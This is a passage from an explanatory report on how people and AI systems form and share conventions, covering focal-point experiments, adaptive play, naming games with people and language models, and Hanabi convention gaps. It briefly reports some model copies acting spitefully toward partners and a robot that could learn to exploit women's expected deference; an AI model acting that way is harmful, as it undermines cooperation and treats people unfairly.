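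The presentation of the game probably explains part of the difference from Crawford and colleagues' results. "Take what is near you" assigns something to each person, as "keep to your own right" does in a corridor, while the letter X assigns nothing to anyone. Isoni and colleagues also suggest, in comparing these studies, that cues may resolve a conflict more easily if they single out a player instead of an option.

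An experiment by Cooper and colleagues in 1993 supports this suggestion. Matching on one option earned the first player 600 points and the second 200, and matching on the other reversed these amounts. When both players chose at the same time, they reached the first player's favourite outcome in only 19% of games. When the first player chose earlier, but the second player couldn't see the choice, the figure rose to 62%. The order gave both players the same idea of whose favourite to choose, even though it revealed nothing about the first player's move. Level-1 off-belief learning would not use this cue, because it treats earlier moves as random.

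A conflict of interest reduces agreement more than unequal payments alone. Isoni and colleagues separated the two in their pizza night game, where the same player gets more in both equilibria. In the game's story, a couple chooses between two pizza restaurants. One of them likes pizza more and will enjoy the evening more wherever they meet, but neither has a reason to hold out for a particular restaurant. Players in this game agreed less often than players with equal payments but more often than players with opposed interests, even when one received 17 and the other 4. A robot and a person could therefore still use a focal point when the person gains far more from a successful pass, provided that neither cares which side they take.

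In a 2019 experiment by Isoni and colleagues, players claimed the nearer disc less often when payments were hidden. Those who knew only the values of their own discs claimed it less often than players who knew that their interests were opposed. Those who knew only that each disc was worth one of two amounts claimed it less often than players who knew that the discs were equal. Two people may therefore need to know that they are both indifferent before they can rely fully on a focal point. A robot that has learned a person's indifference from private feedback meets only half of this condition, because the person may not know whether the robot's owner cares about the side.

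Groups may be easier to predict than individuals. In 2019, Sitzia and Zheng repeated some of these games with two people making each decision together. The pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payments were nearly equal.

### Culture, wording and competing cues

Which option stands out depends on what people know. Schelling's respondents thought of Grand Central partly because they were used to arriving there, and a group that usually flew to New York might have chosen somewhere else. A robot trained on the respondents' answers would have learned something about how people from New Haven travel by train, as well as about how people coordinate.

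In 2014, Jackson and Xing tested for a cultural difference by pairing players from the United States and India. Players chose among three labels: Purple, which favoured one player, Orange, which favoured the other, and Green, which gave both the same middling amount. Without a prompt, players chose Green most often. When the researchers made one of the unequal options stand out, Indian players were more likely than American players to follow the prompt. Americans responded more strongly when the prompt pointed to the equal split. The same prompt can therefore work better with one group than with another, and a robot that had learned its effect in one country could misjudge it in another.

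People use some cues that a designer would not want a robot to copy. In a 2000 study by Holm, Swedish men and women who knew their partner's sex were more likely to hold out for their own favourite outcome against a woman than against a man. This helped mixed pairs coordinate, at the women's expense, but made pairs of women more likely to fail to coordinate. A robot trained to predict people's choices as accurately as possible could learn to do the same, and it would coordinate more often with women who expected to give way.

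Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) found that people matched less often when they chose from a short list than when they could give any answer. Each rule that people used would have produced more matches with the short list if everyone had followed it, but people tended to use different rules for lists than for open questions. A designer who offers people a menu of conventions to simplify the choice could therefore make silent coordination harder.

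Cues can also favor different options. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, two players held four aces between them, which were worth £10 together and nothing apart. Each player secretly demanded a share, and both were paid only if their demands totaled £10 or less. When each held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three and the other held one, both an equal split and a proportional split of £7.50 and £2.50 stood out. About half the players in each position demanded £5. Among those with three aces, 12% demanded £7.50 and 24% demanded £6, apparently as a compromise. A demand for £6 fails if the partner demands £5, because the total exceeds £10.

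In the corridor, a painted arrow might point left while local custom is to keep right, and no position halfway between the two would let both parties pass. The robot needs to know which cue people follow when the two conflict, not just that both are salient. The most direct evidence would come from watching people pass each other where both cues are present.

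## How do conventions form and spread through repeated play?

A person and a robot who block each other in a corridor usually get another try, either a moment later or the next morning. Suppose the person moved to their own left and the robot to its own right. If each copies the other's last move, the person goes right, the robot goes left, and they block each other again. This continues for as long as both keep copying. They also block each other again if each repeats their own move and waits for the other to adjust. They get past each other on the next try only if one copies and the other repeats.

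| | Robot repeats | Robot copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Person repeats** | Clash | Both left |
| **Person copies** | Both right | Clash |

After a clash, the robot and the person can reach the same side only if one switches and the other stays, so they need different rules. Who switches matters as much as which side they end up on. If both knew that the robot always switches after a clash and the person never does, they would clash at most once, even with no custom about sides.

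### Two parties with nothing to tell them apart

Two robots running the same software have no such difference in roles, because both follow the same rule after a clash. If each independently switches sides with probability s, they match when exactly one switches, and the probability of that is 2s(1 − s). This is 0 if they always switch or never do, and it peaks at ½ when s is ½, so identical parties do best after a clash if each tosses its own coin to decide whether to switch.

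*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) works out the best way to play certain repeated coordination games when players have identical preferences but are unsure how their partners will respond. With two options and no shared labels or roles, both players choose at random until they match, then repeat the choice that worked. They have an even chance of matching in each round, so they first match in the second round on average. The chance that they have failed to match after five rounds is 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 8 for Boutilier's agents, which count each other's past moves and get a fresh chance to match only every second round. With fixed roles, the average falls to 1½ rounds, and no pair needs more than two.

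Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain that coordinating can be easier with three options than with two. Suppose two robots have to meet at one of three charging points and have no shared names for them. Each picks a point at random. If they miss each other, each rules out the two points they chose. Both are left with the same third point, so they meet there in the second round. On average, they need 1⅔ rounds to meet. A third option lowers the chance of matching in a single encounter from ½ to ⅓, but it helps when the robots can try again because a failure leaves exactly one point that neither has tried.

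Randomising can also create roles. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, studied identical players in games such as the battle of the sexes, where one has to give way. They randomise until their actions differ, and then need a convention that turns this difference into a plan for later rounds. When the players' interests coincide completely, several such conventions are equally good, so the players must also coordinate on which one to use. A slight conflict of interest often leaves a single best convention. Crawford and colleagues found the reverse in single encounters, where a ten-cent conflict was enough to spoil coordination, but they studied students rather than Bhaskar's ideal players.

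### Whether a match will last

Goyal and Janssen doubt that rational players can rely even on repeating what worked, because switching sides together would work just as well. Treutlein and colleagues later found the same ambiguity in Other-Play. A long run of successful coordination doesn't remove it, because any finite record fits many rules that prescribe different actions for the next encounter.

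What counts as repeating a convention also depends on how each party describes the first encounter. Suppose a robot walking north and a person walking south pass each other by keeping to their own right. An hour later they meet again on the way back. If the robot repeats "keep right" and the person repeats "keep to the same wall", both take the west side and block each other. Each may think the other has changed the rule.

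A robot could instead start with beliefs about a person's whole pattern of play and update them by Bayes' rule. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learners eventually predict each other correctly, provided that their starting beliefs give some probability to what the other will actually do. Goyal and Janssen object that this condition is very demanding. Suppose the robot believes that the person, who now keeps right, has a ⅔ chance at each encounter of switching to the left for good. If the person always keeps right, the robot will expect left with probability ⅔ at every encounter, however many times it has been wrong. If it had started with a 1% probability that the person always keeps right, it would have thought right more likely than left after four encounters.

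Goyal and Janssen conclude that people need some shared convention before they can learn a new one. People already share a strong habit of repeating what worked, so a robot's designer mainly has to make sure that the robot also repeats what worked and describes the sides as people do.

Boutilier adds a rule for when to stop learning. Each agent drops an option only on evidence both can see, such as where they ended up. If both finish on the left, they keep left from then on, even if both were aiming right and slipped. Agents that relied on private evidence might commit to different sides and never reconsider.

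### Adaptive play in a population

Most people coordinate with many different partners. At the Saturday farmers' market in Madison, Wisconsin, visitors walk anticlockwise around the Capitol square. *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011) uses this custom to introduce the standard theory of how such rules arise. Walking clockwise would work as well if everyone did it, but anyone who tried it now would be walking against the crowd.

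The theory comes from Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, which describes a process called adaptive play. In each period, two randomly chosen people from a large population play the game. Each sees only a random sample from the record of recent encounters and makes the best reply to what people did in that sample. Occasionally someone makes a mistake or experiments. Sampling breaks cycles like the endless swap because two people who see different parts of the record can respond differently. Young's result that play settles on a convention holds only if the sample is small enough relative to the record, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* notes.

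*Evolution of Social Conventions* analyzes a version small enough to solve exactly. The record holds only the last two encounters, or four moves, and every player sees all four. Each player chooses the side that appears more often in the record and tosses a coin if the two sides are tied. If no one makes mistakes, the players eventually all settle on one side and stay there. If both players went left in the first encounter and both went right in the second, the probability that everyone settles on the right is 80%.

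No convention is permanent if players sometimes make mistakes. When players choose at random 10% of the time, the record is all left about 40% of the time and all right about 40% of the time, with brief mixtures in between. Changing the convention takes two mistakes close together, so changes become much rarer as players make fewer mistakes. At 10% random play, each convention lasts for roughly 150 encounters. At 0.01%, each lasts for more than 100 million, and a society that starts on the left has a 99.3% chance of being on the left after a million encounters.

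A convention is stochastically stable if society still spends a positive share of its time in it as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In games with two players and two actions, the stochastically stable convention is usually the risk-dominant equilibrium. When the conventions are equally good, both are stable and society spends half its time in each. The theory therefore predicts long periods on one side and rare, sudden changes to the other, but not which side people will keep to. It also predicts that two separate buildings may settle on different sides by chance.

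*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) gives an example of how long a habit can last. In the early 1960s, the United States changed its pension rules so that retiring at any age from 62 to 65 gave the same expected benefits. Retirements still peaked at 65 well into the 1990s. Retirement is not a pure coordination game, but this example shows that making another option equally good may do little to move people from a familiar one.

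### Naming experiments with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether large groups can reach a convention when nobody is trying to create one. They showed pairs of people a picture of a face and asked both to name it at the same time. Each pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Everyone then switched partners and named the same face again, without knowing how many people were taking part. Nobody earned extra if the whole group agreed.

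The outcome depended on who met whom. In some groups of 24, each person had only four possible partners, either neighbours on a ring or people chosen at random. In others, anyone could meet anyone.

| Who could meet | Success rate | Most popular name |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours on a ring | As high as 50% by round 4, but never above 75% | At most 45% of people |
| Four partners chosen at random | Never above 75% | About a third of people on average |
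| Anyone | Low at first, then 100% | Everyone by rounds 20 to 22 |

People with few partners quickly agreed with them on a name, but different clusters settled on different names, which competed where the clusters met. People who could meet anyone failed to agree more often at first, but those failures kept small clusters from settling on their own names. Groups of 48 followed the same pattern. A robot that works in every wing of a hospital may therefore encounter several established conventions, even if all the staff work for the same employer and nobody prefers one side to the other.

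Three years later, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran a related experiment to measure how many people it takes to overturn a convention. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, they placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, they added confederates who always used a different one. The groups were paired, and confederates made up less than a quarter of one group in each pair and at least a quarter of the other.

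In the smaller-minority groups, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of people adopted it, and with 31% the whole group did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter of a group can overturn the convention used by the other three quarters because people see only their own recent partners. Centola and colleagues found that a rule in which people respond to roughly their last 9 to 13 encounters predicted 80% of choices. Suppose someone remembers 12 partners and uses whichever name was more common among them, tossing a coin for ties. If 15% of partners are confederates using the new name and everyone else keeps the old one, this person has about a 0.3% chance of switching at any moment. At 25%, the chance is about 3.4%. Each person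 who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so the minority can take over if people switch faster than they switch back.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, the threshold is lower when people have shorter memories and slightly higher when they are attached to the old convention. Their participants had no history with the names and lost money whenever they failed to match. People who have kept to the right since childhood would probably be harder to persuade to switch.

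### Naming experiments with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated both experiments with language models as the players. Each population contained 24 copies of one model: Llama-2, Llama-3 or Llama-3.1 from Meta, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. In each encounter, two copies each chose one of ten letters. If their choices matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. The prompt listed a copy's last five encounters, with both choices and the score, but didn't mention a wider population. The program shuffled the letters each time so that no letter had the advantage of always coming first.

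Copies of each of the four models settled on a shared letter. Three models did so by about round 15, and Llama-2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of up to 200 copies also converged, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, although equally good letters should win about equally often. This was partly because copies with no memory overwhelmingly chose A when the list included the whole alphabet, and the population then agreed on A. But favourites also emerged when the researchers detected no preference in a copy's first choice. The probabilities below are for Llama-3.1 choosing between Q and M.

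| What the copy remembers | Chance that it chooses M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| It chose Q and its partner chose M | 95.1% |
| It chose M and its partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| It chose Q, then M, and clashed both times | 54.9% |
| It chose M, then Q, and clashed both times | 84.8% |

After one mismatch, the model nearly always copies its partner's last choice. Two copies that met only each other would therefore swap letters, with about a 5% chance of matching on the second try, compared with 50% if they chose at random. After a second mismatch, both lean towards M. They then match 53% of the time, and 87% of those matches are on M. In the population, the chance of choosing M rises to 56% by the third encounter, and each success then reinforces it. The bias is in how the model responds to a history of mismatches, so a test of only its first choice would miss it.

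Ashery and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test models in groups as well as individually. They found similar biases with differently worded prompts, with random strings in place of letters, and in a version of Llama-3.1 without instruction training. Some copies also wrongly treated the partner as an opponent, accepting a loss to lower the partner's score.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied much more than in the experiment with people, from 2% of the population for one of Llama-3's conventions to 67% for one of Llama-2's. The letter that tended to win from a fresh start was also harder to displace. In Llama-3.1 populations, even when every copy remembered only the weaker letter, the population drifted to the stronger one without any committed agents.

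One criticism is that the models may have been trained on text about naming games and simply reproduced the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how language models behave in an established experiment, not to prove that conventions would emerge under any conditions. The criticism somewhat weakens the finding that populations converge, since the literature already reports convergence. It does less to explain why Llama-3.1 settles on M, since nothing in published work on naming games favours M over Q.

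Newer studies suggest that quick agreement isn't limited to those four models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that converged did so faster than the simple agents of the classical naming game, which needed a median of 2,076 encounters. The fastest model was 28 times as quick. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed to converge in one of its three runs. In a separate run, six committed agents in a group of 24 overturned a convention after 162 encounters, or 13 to 14 per agent. Committed agents made up 25% of the group, the same share as in the experiment with people, but the researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't establish a threshold.

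*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games, instead of using identical copies of one model, and found that the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models had more influence because they stuck more firmly to whichever name was most common in their memory. If the same holds outside the laboratory, the most capable systems will tend to set conventions for weaker ones, whether or not anyone intends it.

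These results come from groups of only AI systems, so a 2% threshold for Llama-3 doesn't mean that 2% of the people in a building could change which side everyone keeps to. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that language models are still unreliable stand-ins for people in social simulations, and Ashery and colleagues name mixed groups of people and AI as a next step.

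### When one AI system favours the same side everywhere

Suppose one company supplies the robots for most buildings, and its software slightly favors passing on the right when it has no other information. At first this makes passing easier, because two robots with the same bias choose the same side more often than two that choose at random. People who have learned to pass one of these robots will also know what to expect from the next.

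Even a tiny lean can settle the convention if everyone shares it. Young's 2015 article includes a version of the model in which people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, as in the earlier equation with the sigmoid. The long-run probability of any pattern of choices is then proportional to

exp{b × [total value of the matches + total liking of each party for its own side]},

where b is again how reliably people choose the better option. If both conventions are equally good, the first total is the same for "everyone right" and "everyone left", and only the second separates them. Let b be 3, and suppose each party likes the right more by just 0.01, where a pass is worth 1. With 100 parties, "everyone right" is then e³, or about 20, times as likely as "everyone left". With 1,000 parties, it is about ten trillion times as likely. If half the parties leaned left instead, the leanings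 would cancel out and neither side would have an advantage. Separately built systems with different quirks would leave the outcome more open than many copies of one system.

This formula describes long-run behavior, which careful players may take a very long time to reach. A robot that always keeps right could change people's habits much sooner, because it would act like Centola and colleagues' confederates. Its share of encounters would matter more than its share of the population. Five robots in a building with 100 people are less than 5% of those present, but if each makes ten times as many trips as a person, about a third of the partners a person meets will be robots, which is above the threshold in the naming experiment. A robot that infers the local convention and follows it would not have this effect.

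Once people have adapted to the robots, the convention is difficult to reverse. Nobody gains by switching sides alone, and a campaign for a new convention would have to change the robots' behavior as well as people's. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) gives the example of Australia, where New South Wales and Victoria had different railway gauges. Trains could not run directly between Sydney and Melbourne until 1962, when a line of the New South Wales gauge reached Melbourne, though the cost of the mismatch had long been obvious.

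Software is easier to change than railway track, since the company can update every robot overnight. But people would still keep right the next morning, and they would clash with the robots until they learned the new side. If its robots account for enough encounters, the company could also switch everyone in a building to the other side without asking the residents.

People who are truly indifferent lose nothing from any of this, and a single convention spares travellers from learning a new one. But a single convention can be worse if groups prefer different sides. Suppose everyone in one town values passing on the left at 1 and on the right at 0.5, and everyone in another town has the opposite preference. With a single convention for both towns, every encounter succeeds and the average value is 0.75. If each town keeps its own convention and visitors don't adapt, encounters within a town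 are worth 1 and encounters between the towns are worth 0. The single convention is then better only if more than a quarter of encounters are between the towns.

If visitors adapt to the town they are in, an encounter between people from different towns is worth 1 to the local and 0.5 to the visitor, an average of 0.75. Separate conventions then give a higher average whenever some encounters take place within a town.

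## Do AI systems share and learn human conventions?

A visitor has to work out a town's convention before adapting to it. The case for inference depends on an AI system being able to do the same with people. This looks easy in the corridor, where there are only two sides and anyone can see which one a person takes. But many other conventions give a word or an action a meaning it wouldn't otherwise have, and an AI system can follow these only if it learns the meaning from examples or already shares it with people from training.

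### Which options stand out to language models

If the same options stood out to people and to a language model, the model could match people on a first encounter without any data about them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests this with questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people, 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. The researchers gave them to more than 20 models and ran each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options. As in the original study, the tasks were picking freely, guessing and matching.

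The main analysis compared people with seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. It used the normalised coordination index, which for five options runs from about 1 (random answers) to 5 (full agreement). When picking freely, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When trying to match, they kept up with people in Amsterdam but fell clearly behind in Nottingham. The gap was largest on these three questions:

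| Options | People trying to match | Models trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually the first on the list |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Most often chocolate |

Choosing the first option works only if both players see the list in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled it. On another question, many models chose 1979 from a list of years because it was the only prime number. People who were guessing what others had picked mostly said 2000.

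Models from one family agree more than a mixed group does. The Llama models alone had an index of 2.50 in Nottingham, compared with 2.18 for people. A high index shows only that the members of a group agree with one another. When the researchers told the models to pick the option that differed most from the rest, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, whereas people had favoured Florida. The models' index on that question was then 2.86, almost the same as the 2.88 for people. With those scores, a person and a model would match at most about 42% of the time, compared with 58% for two people.

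The researchers also calculated the index for a pool of answers from people and from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In Nottingham, it was 0.87 lower than for people alone, or about 1.31. If half the answers came from each, a quarter of the possible pairs were two people, a quarter were two runs of the model, and half were one of each. Even if the model's runs agreed with one another only at the chance level of 1, the mixed pairs would have scored

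2 × (1.31 − ¼ × 2.18 − ¼ × 1) ≈ 1.03.

If the model's runs agreed more than that, the mixed pairs scored lower. A person and the model therefore matched about as often as they would have by choosing at random, or less. But the prompt had described the partner as another language model, so the model had not been asked to match a person.

Longer reasoning didn't help. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the shuffled list. A prompt about culture was more useful. It told the model that it came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and to choose what two people from there would like. With this prompt, the models agreed with one another at least as much as people did in both cities, and nearly always chose Saturday night from the list of times. In the mixed pool, the shortfall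 shrank from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

This prompt both mentioned culture and changed the partner, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Local knowledge could also mislead the model. GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. The human answers come from a study published in 2010 with only about 50 people in each city, and the seven models are well behind the best systems of late 2026. The results are better evidence that agreement among AI systems can hide a mismatch with people than of how large the mismatch is today.

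A cue in the layout of a game worked better. In a version of the bargaining table, both players assign every disc to one player or the other, and both lose a fifth of a disc's value if they disagree about it. The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of students. Across the games, two students together earned 51.5 points, while a student and the model earned 60.8. But a student and a program that gave each disc to the nearer player earned 65.6, so a designer who knows which cue people use may do better by programming it in.

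### Building a convention in conversation

Partners who start without a shared convention can sometimes build one. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, two partners see the same ten tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One partner describes a figure, the other has to find it, and they swap roles every turn. They go through all ten figures five times and learn after each turn whether they succeeded. Pairs of people usually start with a full description of a figure and end with a short name, such as "the ice skater".

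The researchers kept data from 109 students in the first experiment. Each was paired with another student or with GPT-5, without being told which. Copies of GPT-5 also played with each other.

| Pair | Correct in first round | Correct in last round | Words per description in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

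The copies of GPT-5 did poorly at first, so they didn't start with the same names for the figures. They improved by reusing wording that both had seen, although their descriptions hardly got shorter. GPT-5 can therefore form a convention from examples in a conversation, but it did much worse with a person than with a copy of itself.

When people described the figures to each other, 68% of their descriptions were analogies, compared with 5% between copies of GPT-5, which mostly described the shapes or mixed the two styles. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name, but GPT-5 went back to a long geometric description on its turn. In every other combination, speakers reused more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed, but GPT-5 showed no clear sign of doing this when it described figures to a person. Conventions depend on both parties repeating what worked, so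 this could explain much of the failure to form them.

In a second experiment, with 142 participants, the researchers tested whether the problem was only one of style. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Descriptions in mixed pairs became about as short as those between people, and GPT-5 reused more of the descriptions that had worked. Accuracy improved but stayed well below that of human pairs, and mixed pairs still reused less of their earlier wording. Copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well with each other, so the new style didn't prevent them from forming conventions.

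The researchers suggest that partners need a shared way of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. That fits the results, but the researchers had refined the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5. A prompt refined with human partners might have closed more of the gap.

People may not notice that they and the AI interpret something differently. Of those paired with the restyled GPT-5, 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% of those paired with the original version. A person who thinks their partner is human may keep using short names, expecting the partner to understand them.

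Training may help models form conventions more than prompting does. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, a 2025 study, Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded models for communicating successfully and efficiently, and the models formed conventions with human listeners. But the model was always the speaker, so it never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed.

### Measuring conventions in a card game

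Researchers can use the card game Hanabi to study conventions that a group already has. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they try to build a pile in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. If someone plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points to all the matching cards in their partner's hand. Experienced players also consider why their partner chose that hint at that moment.

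Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better people do than the literal content of the hints would allow. For every card someone plays, they calculate the probability of failure from the hints and the cards in view, ignoring why the partner gave those hints. They then define

convention gap = average predicted probability of failure − actual failure rate.

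Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3, so the card will succeed only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. After ruling out the cards in view, the player has eight possibilities left: one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two blue 4s. Three of the eight would succeed, so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

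Fukushima and colleagues prove that over many games the gap is zero if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The proof assumes a fair shuffle and a player who uses only what happened in the game. Under those assumptions, a positive gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. But a partner who tends to point to playable cards also produces a positive gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the two shared a convention.

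The table covers 9,017 plays from games between people and 15,472 plays that people made with AI partners.

| Person's partner | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Any of three AI programs | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

In a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, people played each game with one of three rule-based programs, Outer, Intentional or Full, assigned at random. Outer gives the person new information about playable cards when it can, without predicting how they will respond. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as requests to play or discard a card.

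People took about the same literal risk with all three programs but failed far more often with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand (39.0%, compared with 36.5% for Full and 36.2% for Intentional). But only 43.5% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. When people responded to a hint by playing a card, they failed 30.8% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the other two. People were probably treating a hint as a signal to play.

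Differences between the people don't explain this result, because all 22 people who had played at least three games with each of Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. An AI partner can therefore be much easier to play with if its designers anticipate how people will read its actions, even if it hasn't learned from human games.

Full could also use some of the extra meaning in people's hints. The cards it played failed 15.4% of the time, compared with a predicted 32.3%. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card unless they were certain it would succeed, so their plays don't show whether they could use this meaning too.

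People sometimes acted on meanings that the programs' hints did not have. When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, the expected failure rate based on the hints' literal content was 68.5% with a human partner and 72.2% with an AI partner. The actual failure rates were 22.3% and 84.3%, far better than expected with human partners but worse with AI partners. One plausible explanation is that people took a hint about another card, or the absence of a warning, as a sign that the card was safe.

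The difference between 26.2 and 16.4 points doesn't measure how far current AI systems lag behind people. The programs date from 2017, and two participants made 53% of the human plays with them, although leaving those two out hardly changes the gap. The human pairs came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they don't represent casual players. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports a gap of 22.1 points even for near-strangers on the site. These near-strangers seem to have arrived with a shared system rather than inferring one from each other's play.

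### Hints that point to a different card

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, published in October 2026, compares these human pairs with agents trained by off-belief learning, in which each level infers more from hints than the level below. The agents' most common situation was playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. In that situation, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level-5 agents. Agents can therefore develop some of the same conventions as people without seeing human games.

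Human players and AI agents differed most clearly on indirect hints, which point to one card but lead the partner to play another. In 193 cases, a human player played an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did, a gap of 63.9 points. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays, and their gap was 6.1 points. The human pattern matches the finesse, a convention taught in the community, in which players agree beforehand which position in the hand such a hint refers to.

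An agent can play well without the finesse convention. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points with copies of themselves, compared with 18.52 for the human pairs. An agent's score with its own copies therefore says little about whether it would interpret a person's finesse correctly. Imitation learning may not solve this either, since programs trained to copy human play kept the conventions that people and agents share but lost those specific to people.

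Wrongly assuming that a partner follows a convention also hurts performance. When level-5 agents played with level-1 agents, the cards they played immediately after a colour hint failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when level-5 agents played with copies of themselves. The mixed pairs averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 averaged by pairs of level-1 agents. To avoid these failures, a level-5 agent would have needed to notice that its partner's hints meant less than it assumed.

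### Learning from recorded games

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, published in 2025, tests how well agents trained on little human data play with human-like partners. These partners are programs that the organisers trained to imitate human play in more than 100,000 two-player games from the same website, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. The organisers released only 1,858 of these games for entrants to learn from.

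The table shows the two-player results. The last column measures error in predicting moves in unseen human games, so lower is better. A "partner to an imitator" is an agent trained with a program that imitated the play in the recorded games.

| Agent | Human games available | Average score out of 25 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins playing together | Over 100,000 | 22.76 | 0.54 |
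| Partner to an imitator | Over 100,000 | 22.59 | 5.00 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Partner to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation followed by self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play alone | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

With the full collection of games, agents trained with an imitator did almost as well as the stand-ins themselves, though the stand-ins had learned from the same games. With only 1,858 games, the same method did worse than off-belief learning, which used no human data. In this test, playing sensibly without knowing the convention worked better than trying to learn it from a small sample.

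That result counts against relying on inference to learn a complicated convention, but less so for a simple one. Cornelisse and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of human driving to reduce collisions sharply. The corridor robot has even less to learn, since it mainly has to distinguish people who keep left from people who keep right. In Hanabi, by contrast, a hint's meaning can depend on the piles, both hands and the earlier hints, and a small sample may contain few examples of a rare convention.

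The table also shows that an agent can predict people's moves well and still coordinate badly with them, so prediction error alone is not enough for choosing a partner. Imitation alone had the lowest prediction error of the agents limited to the small collection, but by far the lowest score. Imitators play badly in positions missing from their training data, and three failed plays end the game with a score of 0. Off-belief learning predicted human moves less accurately but was a much better partner.

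Because the community writes its conventions down, a language model could read them instead of inferring them from games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in early 2025, averaged 5.43 points without a description of the conventions and 9.91 with one. In each condition, it scored 0 in at least half its games. In three-player games, the description made little difference (14.38 without it and 14.62 with it). The organisers ran only 100 games in each condition and didn't train DeepSeek-R1 for Hanabi. A newer model, or one trained for the game, might use the description better.

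All these scores come from games with stand-ins, and the organisers say tests with people are still needed. The stand-ins respond to what has happened in a game but don't learn from one game to the next. A person who saw the same hint fail twice might stop using it or explain what it meant.

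## Do people follow a proposed convention?

Explaining a hint or naming a side of the corridor helps only if the other person acts on it. In theory, an indifferent person should follow an honest proposal, since they lose nothing by doing so. Economists have tested this by pairing strangers, paying them for matching choices, and varying who may make a suggestion beforehand.

The test closest to the corridor comes from *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), in which both players received the same public suggestion and were free to ignore it. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that when three options were equally good and treated both players alike, players matched 98% of the time with a suggestion and 40% without one. Random choices would have matched a third of the time.

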